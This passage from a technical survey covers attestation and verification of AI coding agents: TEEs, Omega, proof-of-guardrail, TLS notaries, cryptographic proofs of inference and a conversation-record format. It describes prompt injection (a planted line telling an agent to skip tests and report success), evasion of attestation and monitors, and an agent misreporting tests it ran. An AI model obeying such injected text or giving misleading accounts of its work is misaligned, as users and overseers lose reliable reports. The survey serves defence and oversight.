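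Messous and colleagues contrast their "measurable, cryptographically verifiable claims" with the abstract capabilities in an earlier draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, which has also expired. But their profile includes a plain-text list of capabilities.

They do handle the most important claim with care. In their layered design, the TEE reports the model hash instead of the agent. They recommend hashing the model file on disk rather than the numbers in memory. This makes the hash easy to compare with a published one, but it doesn't show whether the numbers in memory still match the file.

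Most agents call their model over the internet, so the agent's machine has no model file to hash. The token then contains only the model's name, which the Verifier can match against an Endorsement from the provider. In the payments case, the maintainer could get a measurement of the agent's own code. Unless the provider attests its own servers, though, the maintainer would have at best the provider's word about which model the agent is running.

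### A complete system: Omega

Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a research system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, with the agents' model on a confidential GPU. Measuring every component for every request would be slow, so they split the measurements according to how often each component changes.

- **Platform.** The processor measures a small trusted monitor, which then measures the system software as it loads. The GPU supplies its own report. The user sends a nonce, checks the reports once, and gets an encrypted channel to this platform.
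- **Application.** Omega hashes the agent's code, the model, any fine-tuned additions to the model, and the agent's policy the first time someone uses them. It keeps the hashes in protected memory.
- **Request.** For each request, Omega hashes the input, the user's own policy and the output.

The report for a request combines the new hashes with the stored ones and a nonce from the user. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

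Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent and about 0.2 seconds for the input and output. If nothing was stored yet, attestation would add about 26 seconds, or roughly 2%, to a twenty-minute session like the one in the payments case. Later requests would need only the 0.2 seconds for the input and output.

The agents themselves ran on average 7% slower than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than in containers, a lighter form of packaging with weaker isolation. Neither figure includes hashing time. The tests also ran without two of the design's protections. One is the hardware barrier between the agents and the system software, which Bodea and colleagues estimate would add at most 0.03% overhead. The other is the trusted boot that measures the system software. The results are good evidence that the overhead of attestation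 is acceptable, but nobody has yet tested the complete design.

Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed the result in it, in the stated configuration. The proof assumes that the attestation built into the processor and the GPU works.

### Hash checks inside the agent's own process

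Having ordinary software compare the agent's settings with an approved list takes far fewer resources. Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested this in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, using a simulation of eight organisations whose agents send each other requests. Just before an agent's model ran, a checker compared the model, the name of the code behind the web-search tool, and a hash of the system prompt with their approved values.

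They ran each attack up to 75 times, across five models and five wordings. The system stopped every attempt to swap the model with the check and none without it. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the task, so only the check revealed the swap. The check raised the share of attempts stopped from 81% to 100% for a poisoned tool and from 27% to 100% for an altered system prompt. Even without it, the models had refused some of these attempts on their own.

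A company can use lightweight checks like these to catch a mistaken configuration, or an edit by somebody who does not control the checker, but not to establish what an untrusted machine is running. The checker ran in the same process as the agent and relied on values the host reported. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can report whatever values would pass the check. They did not measure the program file, the container or the host itself. For the tool, they compared module and function names, so altered code that kept both names would apparently pass.

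They have also released a software package in which the caller's host sends a signed report, which the receiving organisation compares with a record signed by the caller's organisation. The signature shows who sent the report, but the host still writes it. In the payments case, the operator owns that host, so the maintainer would again be relying on the operator's word.

### Prompts and tools that change every week

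Operators can revise a system prompt much more often than they release new software. Many prompts also include the date or notes about the user's project, so the hash may differ in every session. A Verifier that accepts only one value of $m_4$ would reject the honest agent almost every day. Messous and colleagues leave prompts and tools as possible future additions. This is a large gap for a coding agent, whose behaviour depends heavily on both.

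One remedy is for the operator to hash a fixed prompt template and put the parts that change, such as the date and project notes, in the conversation record. A reviewer could also approve ten prompts and let the operator switch between them, since Birkholz and colleagues allow a Verifier to accept any member of a set of Reference Values. Because the prompt comes last in the chain, a new one leaves $m_1$ to $m_3$ unchanged, and nobody has to approve the code and the model again.

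Tools are harder to attest. The agent's machine can hash a tool that it runs itself, though this requires frequent re-signing, as Zhou's certificates also do. It cannot hash a tool on someone else's server, so in the payments case, only the company behind the test runner can attest what the test runner is.

Another option is to measure the rules that limit the agent, which change less often than its prompt. In Omega, a policy engine outside the agent checks every tool call, and the attestation covers both the engine and the policy. A maintainer who required a rule that the agent may merge only after the user confirms could worry less about the wording of the prompt.

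Bodea and colleagues tested such rules against five types of prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The rules cut the share of attacks that led to a harmful tool call from about 98% to zero, although for one type this depended on the user declining a confirmation request. The researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so the result is little evidence of how well such rules stop attacks that their author did not foresee. The rules also only partly restored the agent's usefulness. With OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B, the agent made the correct tool call 99% of the time normally, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the rules on.

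### Tying an audit to a hash

Suppose attestation works perfectly, and the maintainer learns that the agent's code has a hash beginning 9f3c. The hash is useless to someone who has never seen the code. The operator can confirm that it matches the current release, but the maintainer wants to know whether that release reports test results honestly.

An auditor can supply the missing link in four steps:

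1. The operator shows the source code to the auditor, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
2. The auditor examines it for specific properties, such as whether the agent reports a test result only for the version of the code it tested.
3. The auditor compiles the source independently and hashes the resulting program.
4. The auditor signs a statement with the hash, the properties examined, the findings and the date.

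The Verifier then adds the hash to its Reference Values. When the machine presents Evidence with the same hash, the maintainer knows that the machine loaded the audited program, without seeing its source. Without attestation, the operator could show the auditor one program and run another. The audit is also necessary, because attestation alone would only identify a program that the maintainer knows nothing about.

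The third step requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same program file. Many build tools insert timestamps or file paths, which change the hash. If the auditor cannot reproduce the operator's file, the audit covers the source code but not necessarily the program that runs.

The auditor could use the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest format, which the RATS working group is developing to deliver Reference Values and Endorsements to Verifiers. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists version 10, dated 2 March 2026. For models, Messous and colleagues similarly suggest a secure catalogue in which Verifiers look up model hashes.

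Nobody can read model weights the way a programmer reads source code, so an audit of a model consists mostly of tests on its behaviour. The hash shows that the test results belong to exactly these weights. But the same weights can behave differently under another system prompt or with other tools, so the auditor should sign the hashes of the whole configuration:

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{aud}},\ h_{\text{code}} \,\|\, h_{\text{weights}} \,\|\, h_{\text{prompt}} \,\|\, \text{scope} \,\|\, \text{date})$$

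The main drawback is that audits go out of date quickly. Any change to the program file produces a new hash, which the auditor's signature does not cover. An operator that releases weekly updates would need a weekly audit, or at least a review of what changed. The operator can reduce this work by putting the critical functions, such as running tests and reporting their results, into a small component that rarely changes and has its own hash.

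A matching hash also doesn't show that the audit was good. The auditor may have missed the bug, checked only other properties, or been too eager to please the operator that paid for the audit. The maintainer should check what the audit covered before relying on the match.

### Changes after the measurement

Attestation describes a system at one moment. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a system's state can change immediately after it produces its Evidence. They also point out that a nonce shows when the hardware signed the measurements but not when it took them. A machine may measure its software at start-up, store the values, and sign them with a new nonce weeks later. Omega reuses stored hashes in a similar way. Reusing stored measurements is reasonable as long as the TEE prevents changes to the software in the meantime.

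*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026; individual draft, version 00, 5 April 2026, expired 7 October 2026) describes a protocol that ties an agent's identity to hardware. Damodaran acknowledges that it does not detect new model weights after enrolment, prompt injection, or changes in behaviour after the agent condenses its earlier context. If the agent's behaviour has drifted, he writes, a valid attestation is a "false signal" that it is still the same agent in practice.

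The proposed response is fresh attestation for each important decision, so the hosting site could demand new Evidence just before the merge. This will show whether the operator has restarted the agent with a different release, but it will catch replaced weights only if the machine hashes them again, which took Omega about 15 seconds.

Prompt injection changes none of the hashes. Suppose a file in the payments library contains the sentence "skip the slow tests and report success", and the coding agent obeys it. The boot image, code, weights and system prompt are still as approved, so an attestation made a second before the merge would pass. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the system stopped 52% of prompt injections both before and after they added the hash checks. To find out what happened in such a case, the maintainer needs a record of what the agent read and did.

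### Physical attacks on the hardware

Everything so far assumes that the chip keeps its signing key secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that undermine this assumption.

Battering RAM and WireTap came first, and both worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation. Keysight (2025) reports that Battering RAM made AMD's hardware attest that a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor was genuine. Keysight wrote on 22 October that neither attack directly applied to newer DDR5 servers. Six days later, researchers behind WireTap published TEE.fail, an extension of their attack that works on DDR5. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail works against the latest products from Intel and AMD, and that it also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on those products.

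The TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system. In some cases, the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Anyone with such a key can sign Evidence for software that is not running in a TEE. The Evidence would contain the right hashes and nonce, and the Verifier would accept it.

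Neither AMD nor Intel has promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel also treats them as out of scope in its *TEE.fail* (2025). Bodea and colleagues exclude them too, and built Omega on the kind of AMD and NVIDIA hardware that TEE.fail affects.

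This position makes sense for a customer who rents a server and mainly worries about hackers or other tenants. It fits the payments dispute badly, because the suspected party may own the machine. If the coding agent runs on the operator's own servers, the operator has the physical access and control that the attack requires, and $1,000 is little compared with what it might owe for a day of double charges. If the operator rents its servers from a large cloud company, it would probably need help from someone inside the data centre, so attestation is much stronger evidence.

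Birkholz and colleagues describe Verifiers that trust only specific machines, rather than every chip from a manufacturer, because anyone with physical access to a device can attack it. The maintainer could insist on a Verifier that accepts only machines in data centres outside the operator's control. Without that restriction, an attestation from the operator's own hardware deserves about as much trust as the operator's log.

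## Tying a particular output to the system that produced it

Even if the hardware is sound and a Verifier confirms that the operator's machine runs release 4.2 of the coding agent, the maintainer still cannot tell whether the message "the tests passed" came from that machine. The operator could keep an approved copy running for anyone who asks for Evidence and generate its actual replies with a cheaper system on another server. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point about workload credentials, which they say authenticate "the container and not the content".

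A signature from the agent's attested key shows only that the message passed through software that held the key. If that software will sign any text the operator gives it, the signature is little evidence of where the text came from. To tie the text to the program that produced it, the measured program has to hash the output it has just produced, and the hardware has to sign that hash together with the measurement. Omega's report for each request does this, but only for operators that run their own model on a confidential GPU.

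### A public wrapper around a private agent

Many developers advertise a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests, replies or tool calls, but users of a remote agent can't see whether it runs. Publishing the whole agent would settle the question, but developers usually want to keep their prompts secret. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) address this problem by making only part of the system public.

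1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program $f$, whose source anyone can read, and loads $f$ into a TEE.
2. The TEE computes the measurement $m$ of $f$.
3. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which $m$ does not cover.
4. A user sends an input $x$. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail, and obtains a response $r$.
5. The wrapper computes $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$, and the TEE signs a document $\sigma$ that contains $m$ and $d$.
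6. The user computes the expected $m$ from the published source and $d$ from the messages they sent and received, then checks both against $\sigma$.

The public source makes $d$ meaningful because anyone can read it and see that the wrapper hashes only responses that have gone through the guardrail. If the developer edits the guardrail, $m$ changes, and if they edit the response afterwards, $d$ no longer matches it. Jin and colleagues simulated the first attack 10 times and the second 100 times, and also changed a random byte of the signed document 100 times. The check rejected every attempt.

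The scheme also allows a shorter version, $d = \mathrm{Hash}(r)$, for cases where the input doesn't matter. The input usually does matter, because without it a developer could take "Yes, that is safe" from one conversation and present it as the answer to another question. Even the full version has no separate nonce, so a cautious user should put a random number in the input.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 and using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. Guardrails and responses took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Producing the signed document added 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail environment in memory. The user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly, but that is better than trusting the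 developer's own hardware.

The guardrails themselves were much less impressive. Llama Guard 3, a content filter, caught 54% of the unsafe material in one test set, and only 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Loki, a fact checker, caught 81% of false claims, and 71% of the claims it flagged were false. So a user may receive valid proof that a filter ran, even though that filter misses almost half of what it should catch.

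Jin and colleagues warn against treating or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. A malicious developer can download the public guardrail and try different wordings until one gets through. Their example is a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false investment advice. An agent that can execute commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail, so they suggest letting the developer add only prompts and other material that cannot execute. A coding agent has to execute commands, so it would need to run them outside the enclave.

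For the payments case, the public part could be a checker that compares the agent's final report with the session transcript, like the detector Yang and colleagues built. The maintainer would then know that the checker had examined this exact report, but not which model wrote it, because the wrapper in these tests called its models through outside APIs.

### A model reached through someone else's API

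*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that call another company's model. VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces. The paper treats the agent's host as an adversary who may swap models, change inputs or invent outputs. This is a reasonable starting point, given the cases it cites of developers impersonating their own supposedly autonomous agents for money. It assumes that outside services, including the model provider, behave as described.

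Each agent has an Agent Identity Document (AID), which lists its model and tools and gives a way to check the output of each. The sample AID for a trading agent contains:

- the model's name, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, and the address of OpenAI's API
- hashes of two small programs, one that turns the agent's text into an API request and one that extracts the answer
- the version of the proof protocol and the public key of the notary that will sign the proofs
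- the same kind of entry for a price feed, which a committee of seven nodes vouches for

The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document:

$$\mathrm{ID}_A = \mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{AID})$$

An operator that switches to another model or notary gets a new identifier. An A2A Agent Card describes an agent's skills, but an AID also specifies how an outsider can check the agent's work.

To prove an output, the host collects one component proof for each model call and tool call. The checker verifies each proof and then checks that they are consistent with each other. For example, if the price feed returned $3,100, the model's next request has to contain $3,100. Grigor and colleagues prove that this combination is sound, but only against attackers that every component proof can withstand, so one dishonest notary is enough to break it. In a related result, Zhou proves that one unverifiable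 agent in a chain breaks verification for every agent after it.

### Proving a TLS session to an outsider

An operator cannot prove to the maintainer what the model provider sent by saving their encrypted conversation. After the opening handshake, TLS protects messages in both directions with keys that both sides know, so the operator could write a fake reply and encrypt it with the right key, and it would look exactly like a message from the provider.

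A notary protocol prevents this by splitting the client's secrets:

1. The operator's software and the notary jointly open a TLS connection to the provider. Neither can complete the session alone. The provider sees an ordinary client.
2. They exchange messages with the provider through a joint computation, in which only the operator's software learns the plaintext.
3. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
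4. The operator reveals selected parts to the checker, which compares them with the commitment. It can hide its API key, for instance.

Grigor and colleagues used an existing protocol called TLSNotary. Their alternative is a TEE proxy, an attested program that sits between the operator and the provider, forwards each message and signs a record of what it forwarded. The proxy is faster, but it handles everything in plaintext, so an attacker who breaks the TEE can read the prompts and API keys. Neither approach needs the provider's help.

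They measured both with short messages, a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte reply:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

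The notary's overhead grows with the length of the transcript, because each request contains the whole conversation so far, but it hardly depends on the size of the model. This overhead is acceptable for VeriTrade, a demonstration agent that makes occasional trading decisions with Claude Haiku 4.5. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds through a TEE proxy.

A coding agent is a much harder case because its prompt can easily reach 100,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes. The notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and the public one accepted at most 4 kilobytes up and 16 down. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep transcripts short. In the payments case, notarising only the call to the test runner would probably make more sense, since that call is small and is what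 the dispute is about.

The maintainer also has to check who ran the notary. Operators can host their own, and an operator that colludes with its notary can get a signature on a conversation that never happened. Running the notary in a TEE reduces this risk and adds modest overhead. A 32-message session took 152 seconds instead of 136. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme also does not stop a host from replaying an old proof or choosing which outputs to reveal. A nonce in the request would prevent replay, but the operator could still ask the same question ten times and show only the best answer.

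Even with an honest notary, the proof shows only that OpenAI's server returned this text to a request that named GPT-4o, not that GPT-4o wrote it.

### Checking which model did the computation

Providers sometimes serve something other than the advertised model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. The paper's own method identifies a model from the distribution of its one-token answers to an everyday question. It can expose a provider that always substitutes another model, but it cannot identify which model wrote a particular reply.

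**Re-execution** is the replay check that Zhou proposes. Its weakness is that some models do not reproduce their own answers. Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can give slightly different results, and a busy server changes the order of its additions depending on how many requests it handles together. These small differences can change a token, and every later token depends on it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely token. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

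Providers can remove variation between runs by changing how they serve models. *EigenAI* (2026) requires every honest run to match bit for bit, because otherwise an honest run that differed by a single bit would look like cheating. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the normal way, recomputes them in a fixed order before releasing them, and goes back if they don't match. Re-execution then takes about as much compute as the original run. But the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the sampling seed, and Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has all of these.

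*SVIP* (2024) has the provider return its hidden states, the internal numbers that a model computes while processing text, along with the reply. Beforehand, *SVIP* trains a small model on a task that it can do well only with hidden states from the specified model. If the small model does badly with the returned states, the provider probably used a different model. The check takes little computation, but it works only for models with public weights. It may also be vulnerable to what Song calls laundering, in which a provider generates the reply with a cheaper model and then runs the advertised model over the finished text. The hidden states would then be genuine even though the advertised model did not choose the words.

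**Succinct proofs.** A provider can also prove the computation itself. The statement is that the output $y$ equals $F(W, x, r)$, where $F$ is the model's calculation, $W$ its weights, $x$ the prompt and $r$ a sampling seed that the provider did not choose. (In this formula, $r$ is the seed and $y$ the response.) The proof works roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to $W$, which works like a hash: it fixes the weights without listing them.
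2. It records every intermediate number in the calculation. The model's rules become equations between these numbers.
3. It encodes the numbers as polynomials and commits to them.
4. The checker tests the equations at random points.

A few random points are enough because two different polynomials of this kind agree almost nowhere. If they have $n$ variables and each coordinate of the point is a random element of a field $\mathbb{F}$, then

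$$\Pr[\text{they agree}] \le \frac{n}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) works with up to about $6 \times 10^{11}$ recorded numbers, which takes about 40 variables, and uses a field of about $2^{124}$ elements. One such test therefore misses a false value with probability below $2^{-118}$. Solberg gives an error of $2^{-103}$ for the whole proof, which combines many tests.

The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The proof is about 141 megabytes, and one CPU core can check it in 19 seconds.

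Sable is not yet suitable for closed models, because its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Sable's proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses only integers, so the provider has to serve that version. On one test set, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

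On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, whose proofs hide the model's weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it handles the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. A proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The overhead per GPU was 72 to 94 times that of ordinary serving.

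Solberg notes that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text, and that an optional setting covers a whole reply by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that somebody has cut short passes as complete. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic tested FlashProve on 1,024 tokens at a time, and Sable's longest test had 16,384. Neither length would cover a coding session with a 100,000-token prompt.

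**Spot checks.** Proving only random parts of the calculation is cheaper, and in Song's design the provider can keep its normal floating-point arithmetic. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, the chance that $k$ random samples all miss it is

$$(1-\sigma)^k.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and Song's default of $k = 105$ for each of three groups of checks, this probability is $2^{-105}$. It must be this small because a dishonest provider can retry until the samples miss its cheating. Even after $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success is about $2^{-41}$.

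At this default, though, Song guarantees nothing about a provider that gets just under half of the work wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proof's overhead by 6.6. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, even at a lighter setting with 153 samples.

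*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) trades much more certainty for speed. The provider commits to every intermediate value, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama 2 7B, and reveals only the values along a selected path through the network. The client checks them in 12 milliseconds. The paper reports that a full proof of that model takes 388 seconds with an older system, zkLLM. Because the client checks so few values, it has a good chance of noticing a different model but could easily miss a small change.

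| Method | Whom or what the checker trusts | Cost per response | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | The TEE and its host; the wrapper's code | 25–38% more time, plus 0.1 s | The public wrapper returned this response to this input |
| TEE proxy | The TEE, with plaintext; the API provider | Up to 18% more time | This server sent this reply |
| TLS notary | The notary; the API provider | 16–77% more time at first; 2 to 8 times as long by message 32 | This server sent this reply |
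| Re-execution | Whoever reruns the model, if not the checker | About one more run | The named model gives this output again |
| Hidden states (SVIP) | The trained test | A small calculation | The hidden states probably came from the named model |
| Full proof (Sable) | Cryptography | 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens; 41–50 times the computing time | The integer model produced every token |
| Full proof (FlashProve) | Cryptography | 72–94 times the serving cost per GPU | By default, the integer model's top choice for one token |
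| Spot checks (FlashProve-Next) | Cryptography; published rounding limits | 450 s of GPU time for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Less than a set share of the work was wrong |

For a dispute like the maintainer's, the notary or TEE proxy is the realistic choice today. Both assume that the model provider is honest, but the maintainer mainly suspects the operator. If one company is both operator and provider, proving that its server sent the reply adds little, and only the methods that check the model's computation would help.

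### Action records bound to platform Evidence

The double charges came from an action, the merge, rather than from a reply. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, individual Internet-Draft, version 05, 18 August 2026) describes a signed record of a single action, called an action evidence package. The package contains an identifier for the action and hashes of the authority for it, the request, the outcome, and the platform Evidence. It can also include a hash of the previous record and a reference that helps auditors match it with other parties' records.

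The agent's own software writes this record, so a maintainer who has only the signature must still trust the operator. Sokolov proposes tying the record to Evidence about the machine, and that Evidence to the record.

The hash of the Evidence ties the record to the machine's measured state. By itself, this is too weak. An operator with access to the record's signing key could keep the genuine Evidence, change the outcome from "2 tests failed" to "all tests passed", and sign a new record that refers to the same Evidence. The hardware therefore has to sign the outcome too. In simplified form,

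$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_C,\ m \,\|\, H(o) \,\|\, n),$$

where $sk_C$ is the chip's key, $m$ the measurement, $o$ the outcome and $n$ the checker's nonce. With a different outcome, $H(o)$ no longer matches $s$. The authority and the request are outside this signature, so they depend on the record's own signature.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the binding on a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores and signs measurements. The checker accepted a fresh, unaltered example, flagged a changed model measurement as "contested", flagged an old signature presented with a new nonce as "expired", and rejected a forged outcome attached to genuine Evidence. The test shows that the mechanism works, but the imitation chip lacks the physical protection of a real one, and the record was made up for the test.

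In a second experiment, Sokolov sent similar Evidence to Veraison, an open-source Verifier. Veraison rejected a changed measurement and an altered signature, but its component for this type of chip never compared the nonce in the Evidence with the one Veraison had sent. An operator could therefore have replayed old Evidence and passed verification. A nonce prevents replay only if the Verifier's rules require it to match.

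Relay is harder to prevent than replay or substitution. The operator could run an unapproved agent on one machine and pass the hash of its outcome to a second machine that runs the approved software. If the second machine's chip signs any hash it receives, the Evidence will have the right measurement, the right outcome and a fresh nonce, even though the approved software didn't produce the outcome. Sokolov acknowledges that even a hardware chip proves only that somebody supplied the hash.

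Preventing a relay requires the measured software to include the recorder, the component that writes the record. The recorder must compute $H(o)$ from what it observed, and no other program can be allowed to request a signature over $H(o)$. The wrapper in proof-of-guardrail follows this pattern by computing $d$ itself. The Evidence should also cover the recorder's public key, so that a record signed with any other key fails the check. In Sokolov's experiments, the Evidence covered the outcome but not this key.

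With all this in place, the maintainer would know that the approved recorder wrote "all tests passed" on a machine in the approved state, but the recorder could still have received a false result. To rule that out, the test runner would have to sign the result itself, or the operator would have to notarise the session in which the runner returned it.

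## What a verifiable conversation record contains

Coding agents already keep logs of their sessions, but these are proprietary and each vendor has its own kind. Birkholz and colleagues complained of this in the slides they took to the IETF, and they propose a common format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* is an individual draft (version 01, 31 August 2026) that describes one agent session as a structured document, usually in JSON, a text format made of named fields. Birkholz and colleagues set seven goals for it:

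1. The record that someone offers as evidence is the same as the conversation that took place.
2. One extensible structure fits most kinds of agent conversation.
3. Remote attestation supports the account of how the recorder made the record.
4. An auditor can check the record afterwards, and the signer cannot disown it.
5. Software can spot anomalies, such as unauthorised tool calls, reasoning that doesn't match actions, or an agent that does worse in evaluations than in ordinary use.
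6. Logs from different vendors translate into the same format.
7. Companies can use the records to show that they comply with regulations.

A data format can help substantially with the second and sixth goals, but it cannot achieve the first, because a recorder can write a false entry in valid form. Other authors have nevertheless started to use the draft. The IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture, which mentions the format, and a draft on agent sessions that depends on it.

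### The fields

The record is a set of nested maps, where a map is a group of named fields.

| Map | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level record | `version`, `id`, `session` | `created`, `vcs`, `recording-agent`, `file-attribution` |
| Session trace (`session`) | `session-id`, `agent-meta`, `entries` | `format`, `session-start`, `session-end`, `environment` |
| Agent metadata (`agent-meta`) | `model-id`, `model-provider` | `models`, `cli-name`, `cli-version` |
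| Recorder (`recording-agent`) | `name` | `version` |
| Environment (`environment`) | `working-dir` | `vcs`, `sandboxes` |
| Version control (`vcs`) | `type` | `revision`, `branch`, `repository` |

The session itself is in `entries`, an ordered list with five types of entry. Any entry can also have an `id`, a `timestamp`, and `children`, which are entries nested inside it.

| Entry | Value of `type` | Other required fields | Other optional fields |
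|---|---|---|---|
| Message | `user` or `assistant` | None | `content`, `model-id`, `parent-id`, `token-usage` |
| Tool call | `tool-call` | `name`, `input` | `call-id` |
| Tool result | `tool-result` | `output` | `call-id`, `status`, `is-error` |
| Reasoning | `reasoning` | `content` | `encrypted`, `subject` |
| System event | `system-event` | `event-type` | `data` |

A record that conforms to the draft may still be of little use, because so much is optional. It can omit every timestamp, and its list of entries can even be empty. A maintainer who wants usable records therefore has to ask for specific fields.

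Here is a short, invented record of the payments session:

```json
{
  "version": "3.0.0-draft",
  "id": "rec-4471",
  "recording-agent": {"name": "harness-log", "version": "4.2"},
  "session": {
    "session-id": "s-0915",
    "agent-meta": {"model-id": "model-x-1", "model-provider": "provider-x"},
    "environment": {"working-dir": "/work/payments"},
    "entries": [
      {"type": "user", "id": "e1", "timestamp": "2026-09-15T13:46:00Z",
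       "content": "Please fix the refund rounding bug."},
      {"type": "reasoning", "id": "e2", "content": "", "encrypted": "pX7kQ2..."},
      {"type": "tool-call", "id": "e3", "call-id": "c1", "name": "run_tests",
       "input": {"revision": "a91f03"}},
      {"type": "tool-result", "id": "e4", "call-id": "c1",
       "output": "212 passed, 0 failed", "status": "success"},
      {"type": "tool-call", "id": "e5", "call-id": "c2", "name": "merge",
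       "input": {"revision": "c71e88"}},
      {"type": "tool-result", "id": "e6", "call-id": "c2",
       "output": "merged", "status": "success"},
      {"type": "assistant", "id": "e7", "parent-id": "e1",
       "timestamp": "2026-09-15T14:06:00Z",
       "content": "The tests passed and I merged the fix."},
      {"type": "system-event", "id": "e8", "event-type": "session-end"}
    ]
  }
}
```

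Both parts of the agent's closing message are true, but the agent tested revision a91f03 and merged revision c71e88. The maintainer can see this only because both tools take a revision as input. If the agent had typed `make test` on the command line, the entry would contain that command but no revision. The `vcs` field would not help much, since it gives one revision for the whole record.

### Pairing calls with results, and rebuilding branches

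An agent may start several tool calls at once and get the results back in a different order. To match them, a program stores each call under its `call-id` and looks up that identifier when it reaches a result. In the record above, `c1` links the test run to "212 passed". Any call still unmatched at the end has no recorded result, perhaps because the session crashed or the recorder dropped an entry. A test run with no recorded result should not count as a pass.

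The IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a slide deck that introduces the format, seems to include an accidental example of a claim that the record doesn't support. An imaginary agent reports "12 tests added and passing". In the trace on a later slide, the agent calls the test suite, and the session ends without a result for that call. The drawing is surely simplified, but a checker that paired calls with results would flag the missing result.

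Conversations can also branch. Suppose the agent's first fix failed its tests, and the operator's software went back to the maintainer's request and started again. Each message can give the `id` of the message it follows as its `parent-id`:

| `id` | `parent-id` | Message |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | None | Please fix the refund rounding bug. |
| m2 | m1 | Two tests fail with this fix. |
| m3 | m1 | The tests passed and I merged the fix. |

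A program rebuilds the conversation by attaching each message to its parent. Here m2 and m3 share the parent m1, so the conversation branched there. Following the parents back from the final message leads from m3 to m1 and misses the failed attempt, so an auditor should read every branch.

Only messages have a `parent-id`. A recorder can nest a tool call among a message's `children`, which makes clear where the call belongs. Otherwise the only clue is the call's position in the list, which isn't enough if two branches ran at the same time.

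### Who spoke, which model, and what it was thinking

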